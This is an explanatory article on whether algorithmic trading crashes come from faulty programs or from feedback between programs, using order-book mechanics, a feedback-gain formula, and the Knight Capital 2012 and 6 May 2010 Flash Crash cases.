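# Whether algorithmic trading crashes came from incompetence or from interaction effects

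## Automated markets, and how to tell a faulty program from a feedback loop

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets. A person sets the aims and limits, and the program chooses the timing, price and size of each order, sometimes within thousandths of a second. These programs do much of the trading on large exchanges. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012) estimated that the fastest of them accounted for about 30% of share trading in the UK and possibly over 60% in the US. A later trade-press article, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, gives just over half for the US.

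Several times since 2010, prices in these markets have dropped steeply and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Traders call this a *flash crash*, after the one that hit US markets on 6 May 2010. Some people blame mistakes that a more competent firm would have avoided, either a bad program or a careless order given to a sound one. Others think the programs mostly worked and the crash came from how they responded to one another. Better trading software should make crashes that start with mistakes rarer, but it may not reduce those that come from interaction.

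### How an electronic market works

Every asset on an electronic exchange has an *order book*, a list of unfilled orders. These are *limit orders*, each with the worst price its owner will accept. The highest buy price in the book is the *bid*, the lowest sell price is the *ask*, and the gap between them is the *spread*. A *market order* has no price limit and trades immediately against the best-priced order in the book. If that order is too small to fill it, the rest trades against the next best.

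Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 500 shares of a company at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.95. Someone sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares, which fills the bids for 500 at $10.00 and 300 at $9.99, plus 200 of the 1,000 at $9.95. The highest bid is now half a percent lower, even though no news has arrived and nobody has changed their mind about the company. If buyers had wanted ten times as many shares at each price, the same sale would have left the highest bid at $10.00. The quantity waiting near the current price is the *market depth*, and a market has *liquidity* when people can trade a lot in it quickly without moving the price much.

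Investors who want to limit their losses often use a *stop order*, which becomes a market order once the price falls to a chosen level. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, warns in *Understanding Order Types* (2026) that the price an investor gets can be far from the level they chose. In the example, a stop order for 1,000 shares at $9.96 would now trigger and sell 800 shares at $9.95 and the other 200 at $9.90.

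*Market makers* offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the spread between the two prices in return for the risk that the price moves while they hold the asset. By 2012, *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade very often and very fast and hold small positions briefly, did most of the market making in shares and futures. A review by the Government Office for Science noted that these firms typically have little capital and no obligation to keep trading when markets are under stress. In ordinary conditions, the arrangement has served investors well. The review found that liquidity had improved and trading costs had fallen, and it found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile. SEC staff reached a similar view in the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), but added that some kinds of algorithmic trading may make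 periods of stress worse.

If a pension fund sent a very large sell order to the market all at once, it would use up the buy orders at one price after another, pushing the price down. It therefore uses an *execution algorithm*, a program that splits the order into small ones and sends them to the market according to a rule. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives the example of a $100 million order split into 100 trades of $1 million. The simplest rule trades equal amounts at regular intervals, and more elaborate ones adjust to market conditions. Selling slowly disturbs the price less but exposes the fund to price changes for longer.

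Investors can also trade a whole basket of shares at once. A *future* is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else at a set date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $50,000 in May 2010, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. An *exchange-traded fund* holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. The fund with the ticker SPY also follows the S&P 500.

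The future, the fund and the underlying shares all give exposure to the same shares, so their prices should match. *Arbitrage* keeps them close. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY or the shares until the gap closes. In a review for the British government, *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) treat arbitrage between trading venues as a stabilising force in normal times. But arbitrage also spreads a burst of selling from one market to the next. If arbitrageurs run short of capital and stop, the prices diverge and other traders no longer know which to trust.

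### Incompetence, interaction or manipulation

The first explanation attributes a crash to a fault within one firm. A program may have a *defect* that makes it do something its owner did not intend, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Or it may correctly follow a *poor instruction*, one that was unwise or mistaken. *Incompetence* here covers both, along with the lack of checks that would have caught them. The columnist Rob Daly took this view of the 2010 crash in *The Telltale Trade*. He wrote that the cause was not systemic and that it "simply was an inopportune trade" by someone who did not know the full depth of the market.

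Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also found weaknesses in trading firms' safeguards in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the ten firms in the sample differed significantly in how well they complied with the rules, and that some of the weaknesses were as basic as out-of-date policies. Lapses like these make accidents more likely, but we cannot infer from them how large an accident becomes once it reaches the market.

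The rival explanation is an *interaction effect*, a market outcome that programs produce by responding to one another and that none would produce alone. The American regulators who investigated the 2010 crash gave this explanation considerable weight, writing that the interaction of execution programs with other trading algorithms "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets" (quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). Zigrand and colleagues argue more generally that "individually prudent" programs can add up to an imprudent market. One of their examples is a market maker's program that widens its spread whenever prices become more volatile. The wider spread protects the program's owner, but it also makes buy and sell orders trade at prices further apart. The program may register this as more volatility and widen the spread again.

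Manipulation is a third possibility. A trader might enter large sell orders, intending to cancel them, so that other people's programs mark the price down. Studies for the Government Office for Science found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased such abuse, but the researchers lacked the detailed data that would settle the question.

### Three questions to ask of a crash

The same three questions apply to every case:

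1. Did any program depart from what its owner meant?
2. Would the fall have happened without that fault?
3. Would each owner, looking only at their own interests, have wanted a different program?

Checking whether a program did what its owner intended finds defects, but it can miss poor instructions, such as an order to sell at any price. To find those, one can ask whether the owner would have chosen a different program beforehand, knowing that such crashes sometimes happen. The question is about the choice beforehand because, in hindsight, everyone who sold at the bottom wishes they had not. A market maker whose program withdraws when prices plunge would usually keep it. Manipulators would also keep theirs, so intent to mislead needs a separate check.

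Two older episodes that Zigrand and colleagues mention lead to different conclusions. In September 2008 a six-year-old story about a reorganisation at United Airlines entered the newsfeeds as breaking news, and the airline's shares sold off heavily. They would not have fallen without the stale story. Programs that scan headlines and trade on them did what their designers had built them to do. The failure was incompetence in the form of a poor instruction, because any owner would have preferred a program that checked the date.

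In the crash of October 1987, by contrast, many funds followed *portfolio insurance*, a rule meant to cap a fund's losses by selling more as prices fell. The selling lowered prices, which triggered more selling. The rule was working as intended. Even if a fund regretted relying on it, dropping it would have removed the fund's protection while the others went on selling.

### Triggers, amplifiers and the feedback gain

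Many crashes have more than one kind of cause, so it helps to separate the *trigger*, which starts a price fall, from the *amplifier*, which makes it larger than the trigger alone would. A mistaken order can be the trigger and a feedback loop the amplifier. Zigrand and colleagues describe the most basic case, a series of stop orders at successively lower prices. A first sale pushes the price down to the highest stop level, the sale from that stop order pushes it to the next level, and so on. In the share example, the stop order at $9.96 took the price to $9.90, which would set off another stop order at $9.92. If the stop orders are too small to push the price to the next level, programs that sell because the price is falling may push it the rest of the way.

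A little algebra shows how much an amplifier can add. Let *d* be the first fall, and let the *feedback gain*, *g*, be the further fall that results from the selling that a one-unit fall sets off. The first fall *d* leads to a second of *gd*, which leads to a third of *g*²*d*, and the total is

*T* = *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + *g*³*d* + …

Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the same series without its first term, so *T* − *gT* = *d*, and

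*T* = *d* / (1 − *g*), when *g* is below 1.

For a first fall of 1%, counting that fall as the first round:

| Feedback gain *g* | Total fall | Part due to feedback | Rounds until 90% of the fall is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 point | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4 points | 11 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 19 points | 45 |

At a gain of 1 or more, the series has no finite sum because each round is at least as large as the one before. The fall continues until something changes the gain. A *circuit breaker*, a rule that pauses trading or blocks trades outside a price band after a large move, can do this. In 2010 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had one that stopped E-mini trading for five seconds when stop orders threatened to cascade. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, so new buyers had time to arrive.

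The formula also shows why arguments about blame tend to go unresolved, because someone who blames the error and someone who blames the interaction can both be right about the same crash. With a gain of 0.8, a mistaken order that knocks 1% off the price ends in a 5% fall. The price would not have fallen at all without the mistake, and would have fallen only 1% without the feedback.

Better software at one firm mainly affects the first fall, *d*. Fixing bugs makes first falls caused by mistakes rarer, but it doesn't change the gain, *g*, and bad news or a large, sensible sale can also cause a first fall. The gain is the amount that traders sell in response to a 1% fall, divided by the amount of selling it takes to move the price by 1%. If those amounts are $40 million and $80 million, the gain is 0.5. If market makers withdraw orders until $50 million is enough to move the price by 1%, the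 gain rises to 0.8. If more traders then adopt the same sell signal and the response grows to $47.5 million, the gain reaches 0.95. A 1% first fall that would have ended at 2% with the original gain now ends at 20%, without any new bugs. If firms halve the number of their mistakes while the gain drifts from 0.8 to 0.9, crashes caused by errors become half as frequent but twice as deep.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012) measured something close to *g* in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. They modelled changes in the E-mini's price as a mixture of those with outside causes, such as news, and those set off by earlier changes. Their *branching ratio*, *n*, is the average number of further changes that each change directly sets off, so the same series gives an average of *n*/(1 − *n*) extra changes for every outside one. They estimated *n* at about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between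 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, with a peak of 0.95 during the 2010 crash. The ratio ignores the size and direction of price changes, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that a 1% fall becomes a 5% fall. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) acknowledges a debate about how best to estimate the ratio.

The formula is a simplification, mainly because it treats the gain as constant. The gain can fall during a crash as stop orders run out, buyers who think the price is absurd step in, and people switch off their programs. Many did so on 20 October 1987, and the portfolio insurers ended up selling only a little over a third of what they had intended. The gain can also jump. Zigrand and colleagues compare markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which started to wobble only once about 156 people were walking on it. Below a similar threshold, traders' reactions largely cancel out, so a gain measured in quiet weeks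 may be a poor guide to the gain in a crash. The trigger and the amplifier are also not always separate, since a faulty program that sells more as prices fall adds to the gain, and repairing it reduces both the trigger and the gain.

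## Knight Capital's faulty software, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a defect in its own software caused Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US shares, to lose control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, the program traded hundreds of millions of shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Most of the detail comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

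### Dormant code on one server in eight

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, much of it for brokers whose customers were small investors. Its SMARS program received a customer's order, the *parent* order, and sent smaller *child* orders to the exchanges until the customer had all the shares.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing its Retail Liquidity Program, which would let small investors trade at prices a fraction of a penny better than the usual ones. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted from its servers.

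Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded through child orders and stopped the function once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. Before the move, Power Peg would have filled a parent order for 500 shares with five child orders of 100 and then stopped, but now it would have kept sending child orders. The fault did no harm for seven years because Knight never switched the function on.

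The programmers then reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no setting on each order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from all eight servers that ran SMARS. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

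When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded the fills but had no link to pass this on to SMARS. The 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. These trades totaled more than 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million per customer order.

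Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and then had to buy. Kirilenko and Lo (2013) recount in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* that the firm could not get most of the trades cancelled and had to unwind them in the open market. The loss was about 7% of the two positions combined. A loss of that size is plausible, since Knight had pushed some prices up by buying and others down by selling, and then had to reverse those trades.

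*Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports a final cost of $461.1 million. Knight also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. It survived on $400 million of emergency financing, and in December its rival Getco agreed to buy it.

### The missed chances to stop it

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when SMARS began to process a separate batch of orders for pre-market trading. One of Knight's internal systems began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled", which named a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. It had sent 97 of these e-mails by 9:30. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls them alerts, but the SEC found that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally did not review them.

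Once trading began, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost at once, but Knight made no such comparison. Most of its controls checked customers' orders as they came in, before they reached SMARS, and those orders were fine. Knight did limit the price of child orders to within 9.5% of the best market price when the parent order arrived, but the limit did not apply to orders received before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, as these 212 were. Even if it had applied, it would not have limited the number of orders.

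The unwanted shares accumulated in the "33 Account", where Knight held, among other things, trades that it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in about a second at the morning's average pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and it had no automatic stop based on the firm's total exposure. Knight already had automatic shut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

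To monitor its firm-wide exposure, Knight relied on people watching PMON, a tool that showed positions after trades had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the exposure limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed positions growing in the 33 Account at the opening, but the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

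Knight's technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Reverting an update is often sensible when something breaks just after it, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends four controls based on the Knight case: check the installation on every server, delete dead code, respond to alerts, and return automatically to the previous version when an update fails. An automatic return would have repeated the technicians' error unless it also reset the flag. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the unwanted orders even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no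 clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

### Why the market as a whole stayed calm

Knight's trading moved many individual stocks. The SEC found that in 75 of them, the price moved by more than 5% and Knight accounted for over 20% of the volume. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's share was over half. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14. Some other traders got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have. Yet the S&P 500 ended the day only 0.3% lower, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

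The SEC did not explain why no wider crash followed, so any answer is an inference. The most likely reason is that Knight's buying and selling nearly cancelled out. Across 154 stocks, its unwanted purchases exceeded its unwanted sales by only about $350 million. The index therefore hardly moved, and arbitrageurs had little price movement to pass on from the shares to the E-mini.

A Chinese case from the following year supports this. On 16 August 2013 a defect at Everbright Securities, a large brokerage, sent out a flood of orders, all to buy. About RMB 7.3 billion (roughly $1.2 billion) of them traded, and the Shanghai Composite index jumped about 6% in two minutes, according to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*. Knight's unwanted positions were more than five times as large. The two markets differ in size and rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests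 that an error in one direction is much more dangerous to an index than a larger error in both directions.

Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, gave some of the credit to rules the agency had introduced after the 2010 crash. Her statement, reproduced in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), cites circuit breakers on single stocks and clearer rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel. Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* reports that circuit breakers halted at least six stocks and that exchange staff slowed others by hand. NPR reported that the exchange also cancelled trades in six stocks at prices 30% or more away from the opening. These measures probably helped in the worst-hit stocks. They explain less well why the rest of the market stayed calm, since the price had moved by more than a tenth in 37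 stocks.

It is harder to tell whether other firms' programs amplified the price moves in single stocks. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) says that other traders' computers saw the burst of activity and "jumped in too", but the article appeared the day after the event and gives no evidence for this. It also assumes that Knight should have been trading only with itself, whereas SMARS was sending real orders to outside exchanges. Knight's share of the volume shows that its own orders put heavy pressure on prices, but not how far prices would have moved if everyone else had ignored them. The calm index does not show that the market's feedback gain was low that day, because the error barely moved the index and so left almost nothing for feedback to enlarge.

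### The market access rule

A rule against this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of that November. It covers brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. They must have controls that block orders once a customer or the firm passes a pre-set credit or capital limit, and that block erroneous orders, including duplicates and those with an unreasonable price or size. Each firm must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

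The controls have to be "reasonably designed", which leaves much to firms' judgement. Knight's compliance department reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that nobody noticed.

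Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A firm that could lose most of its capital in a morning has a strong reason to prevent defects even without a regulator, but it has much less reason to change a program that works well for the firm and harms the market only in combination with other programs.

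### Carelessness or commercial pressure

On the facts in the SEC's order, this looks like plain incompetence. SMARS did something Knight never intended, the 37 stocks would not have moved as they did without the fault, and Knight would obviously have chosen a different program beforehand. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. Acting on the e-mails might also have prevented it, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) largely agrees, blaming the dead code, the manual installation and the lack of safety checks. It adds that an installation script failed silently, which is not among the SEC's findings. None of the remedies required new technology or knowledge of what other traders' programs would do.

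Others accept that Knight was careless but think that competition makes this sort of carelessness hard to avoid. Regulators approved the exchange's new program on 3 July and it started on 1 August, which left Knight four weeks to prepare. According to Fortune, the exchange partly meant the program to take business away from Knight. Knight had argued against it in a letter to the SEC, but staying out once it went ahead would have risked losing customers. Kirilenko and Lo call Knight's fall "a consequence of the technological arms race" between exchanges and brokers. Knight also had to keep up with three other changes to trading rules that the exchange issued on the same day, according to Gandel's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012).

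Time pressure could explain a rushed installation, but it does not explain Knight's earlier failures well. The firm had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years and had lacked adequate controls for more than a year after the market access rule took effect.

How Knight handled an earlier accident is better evidence for the pessimists. One weekend in October 2011, the firm used test data to practise recovering from a disaster. On Monday, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data to produce real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

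Knight was at fault, since it had a warning ten months before the disaster, when it lost $7.5 million. But its response was ordinary for a business. Companies fix whatever caused the latest loss and go back to the work that earns money, and there was little sign that Knight's next loss would be 60 times as large. Firms that learn this way rarely repeat the same accident, but they keep having new ones.

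*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) goes further and predicts another catastrophic glitch, however good the industry's quality control is. It compares such events to quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally gets through a barrier that should stop it. The analogy is weak because it gives no way to estimate how often glitches will happen or how much a second check would help. The paper is more useful when it advises firms to plan how to contain the damage as well as how to prevent the error.

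Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, make a more careful case, based partly on 189 interviews with market participants. They use the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, which holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and too quickly for people to step in. Knight fits this fairly well. The moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, and the staff could not untangle them in time. Even so, Min and Borch recommend better practices inside firms, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. Perrow's theory gives reason to doubt that such accidents will ever stop, but it doesn't show that Knight's was unavoidable, since many simple checks would have caught it.

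### Later failures, and the case for automatic shut-offs

Everbright was one of two more firms that had serious software failures within a week of each other in August 2013. Its trading system had been in use for fewer than 15 trading days, according to Chen (2013) in *Error costs Everbright millions*, and the department that ran it had never been part of the firm's internal risk controls. The Chinese regulator's statement, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, lists a failure of "quota control" among the system's design defects. The exchange could not make up for the missing checks. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that every order complied with the exchange's trading rules. The exchange's monitoring system issued dozens of alerts, but the buying took only about two minutes.

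Four days later, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to US options exchanges. Because of a configuration error, it had sent out live orders that were supposed to wait for certain conditions, all at a price of $1. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Unlike Knight, Goldman had automatic blocks that cut off its orders when they went out too fast, but the SEC (2015) found that an employee had lifted several of them. The exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades, while Knight had mostly been unable to arrange this for its own. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty.

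These cases do not show whether such failures have since become rarer. Firms may not disclose smaller losses, and some later accidents had other causes, such as Citigroup's in 2022, which began with a trader's mistaken order. Newer trading systems still have defects. *AllPath* (2026) lists twenty incidents and defects in a trading agent built on a language model. A reviewer caught some of them before the code was deployed, and others appeared only in live trading.

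In one mode of the same system, a person had to approve each trade, which took roughly 20 to 120 minutes. After that delay, some trades in volatile stocks went through at prices that no longer met the conditions that had prompted them. The account held only simulated money, but a high-frequency trader could not work with even a fraction of that delay, so its checks have to be automatic.

The bluntest of these is a *kill switch*, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. Min and Borch found that trading firms generally had one. They describe how Tyler Capital, a London firm, used its kill switch in February 2017 after a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables it used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The trading program was still working, but the staff could no longer watch it closely enough. Tyler was more careful than the other firms in the study, yet it took almost 30 minutes to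 act, and Knight was ruined in 45. Min and Borch think that most firms would react much faster to a critical fault, but they also conclude that people will need automatic systems to back them up.

With a defect like Knight's, an early stop is good for everyone, because the faulty program is the source of the disorder. When a market maker's program is sound and the market is behaving strangely, shutting down protects the firm, but if many firms do so at once, market depth shrinks and the feedback gain rises. Min and Borch warn that firms' safety measures can make a market less stable in this way, and suggest stronger obligations on market makers to keep trading through turbulence. At the London Stock Exchange, for example, market makers in derivatives had to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Kirilenko and Lo point out that such duties are expensive and that some firms might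 respond by giving up market making.

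## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. One investor had placed a very large sell order, and many firms' programs stopped trading at the same time. In the Knight incident, by contrast, the firm's buying and selling nearly cancelled out, and other firms kept trading.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. They released it on 30 September 2010, after a preliminary version on 18 May (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The summary of *Findings* follows parts of the afternoon almost second by second (edited version in MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). Academics later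 disputed the report's explanation of the crash, and US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini that day. The order of events is less contested. All times are New York time.

### A thin market by half past two

The day began with bad news about European government debt, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default rose. At about 1 p.m. the euro began to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around the same time, the New York Stock Exchange's automatic pauses in individual stocks became unusually frequent. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5%. The VIX, which measures how much movement investors expect in the S&P 500, had risen 22.5% since the opening.

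The value of waiting buy orders had also fallen. In the E-mini future, it dropped from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. In the SPY fund, it dropped from about $275 million to $220 million. None of this was alarming in itself. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described the day up to that point as a significant decline but not an extraordinary one.

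### A sale tied to trading volume

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The order was larger than all the buy orders then waiting in the E-mini combined. The staff did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, based in Kansas. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the sale as a hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. If share prices kept falling, the company's profit on the futures it had sold would offset some of the losses on the shares it still held.

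The company chose to sell through an execution algorithm, though it could have asked a broker to arrange one large trade or had its staff enter the orders by hand. It set the algorithm to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. It set no price limit or timetable, so the algorithm would sell at any price and finish as soon as the volume allowed.

Tying a sale to volume is often sensible, because when trading is heavy there are usually many willing buyers and a large seller stands out less. CME Group pointed out that the orders were small and that nobody else in the market knew their total size. But the company had been more cautious in an earlier sale at least as large, when it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that sale, compared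 with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

The rule is weak because volume can rise without anyone wanting to keep what they buy. If a contract passes through five traders in a minute, it adds five to the volume, but at most one of them keeps it. The program's own sales can start such a chain, and the extra volume then makes the program sell faster. Marron, an economist, describes this loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

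An invented example shows when the loop would run away. Suppose that 10,000 contracts trade each minute for reasons unrelated to the sale, and that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the same minute, counting the sale itself. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + *ms*).

Each extra contract sold in one minute therefore adds 0.09*m* contracts to the next minute's sales. If 0.09*m* is below 1, sales settle at 900 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute.

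| Contracts traded per contract sold, *m* | Extra sales next minute per contract sold | Sales per minute settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 3,214 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit |

The sale feeds itself once *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11 contracts. That count includes the contract the program sold, so other traders need to add only about 10. They would have to add about 11 if the program excluded its own sales from the volume it measured, but the summary refers simply to "the trading volume", which suggests that the program counted them.

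*m* cannot be calculated from the actual volume that afternoon, because it depends on how much of the trading would not have happened without the sale. A program that sells 9% of the volume will always end up with about 11 contracts traded for each one it sells, even in a calm market where nobody reacts to it. Kirilenko and colleagues put the rise in volume at 14 times the size of the 75,000-contract sale, which looks comfortably above the threshold, but that figure does not show that *m* was above it.

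The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) calls the loop speculation and argues that the staff should have demonstrated it, for example with a simulated market. This criticism is fair for half of the loop, because the staff had to infer that the selling had raised the volume. They didn't have to infer that higher volume would mean faster selling, because the program's rule guaranteed it.

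### From 2:41 to the low

At first, the market absorbed the sales. Some buyers were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were arbitrageurs, who passed the selling on to SPY and the underlying shares. High-frequency traders also bought, and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts.

That was close to the most they would hold. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active accounts of this kind over four days, including the day of the crash, and their combined holding never went much above 4,000 contracts. The mutual fund company still had tens of thousands to sell.

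Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their 3,300 contracts. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000, over 33% of the total volume. The program sped up as the volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in four minutes.

The staff seem to have reached the figure of 140,000 contracts by adding high-frequency traders' purchases to their sales. If 140,000 were instead a third of the contracts that changed hands, about 420,000 would have traded in four minutes. Yet the program sold only about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45, and if that was 9% of the volume, about 390,000 traded in the whole 13 minutes. The numbers fit better if the high-frequency traders bought about 70,000 contracts and sold about 70,000, out of some 210,000 that changed hands. In that case,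 dividing 140,000 by the program's sales would overstate the high-frequency trading per contract sold by a factor of two.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staff called this "hot potato" trading, because the firms were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. Any one firm could reduce its holding this way, but a sale from one high-frequency trader to another left the group's total unchanged. The program's 9% rule gave these trades the same weight as purchases by a pension fund that meant to keep the contracts for years.

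By then, buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. These orders covered fewer than 1,100 contracts, which the program would have sold in about 25 seconds at its average pace since 2:32. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds to its low for the day, 1,056. The SPY fund had kept about a quarter of its early depth. Its waiting buy orders were equivalent to about 1,200 E-minis, more than the E-mini market itself had, although SPY was normally a much thinner market.

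CME Group stressed how small the program's share of the selling was. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and in the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but its figures could be accurate even if the program was speeding up. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, which is only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume has doubled.

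Other investors were selling heavily too. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the day's 15,422 trading accounts by how they behaved. They called an account a *fundamental* buyer or seller if its net position at the end of the day was at least 15% of its trading volume that day. *Opportunistic* traders, who included many arbitrageurs, both bought and sold during the day but let their holdings vary more than high-frequency traders did. The table gives each group's purchases minus its sales, in contracts. The last row is the remainder, since total purchases must equal total sales.

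| Group | Fall, 2:32–2:45 | Recovery, 2:45–3:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers, including the mutual fund company | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| Everyone else, including high-frequency traders | +2,488 | −4,101 |

The program's 35,000 contracts made up about 40% of the fundamental sellers' net sales while prices fell. These sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and opportunistic traders bought nearly all of the difference. High-frequency traders traded heavily but absorbed very little of the excess.

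### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's circuit breaker, called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange stops matching orders if the latest price would set off a chain of stop orders that would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points (about 0.6%) in either direction. The halt begins before the chain can run, and the exchange still accepts new orders during it. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Stop Logic had already halted the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

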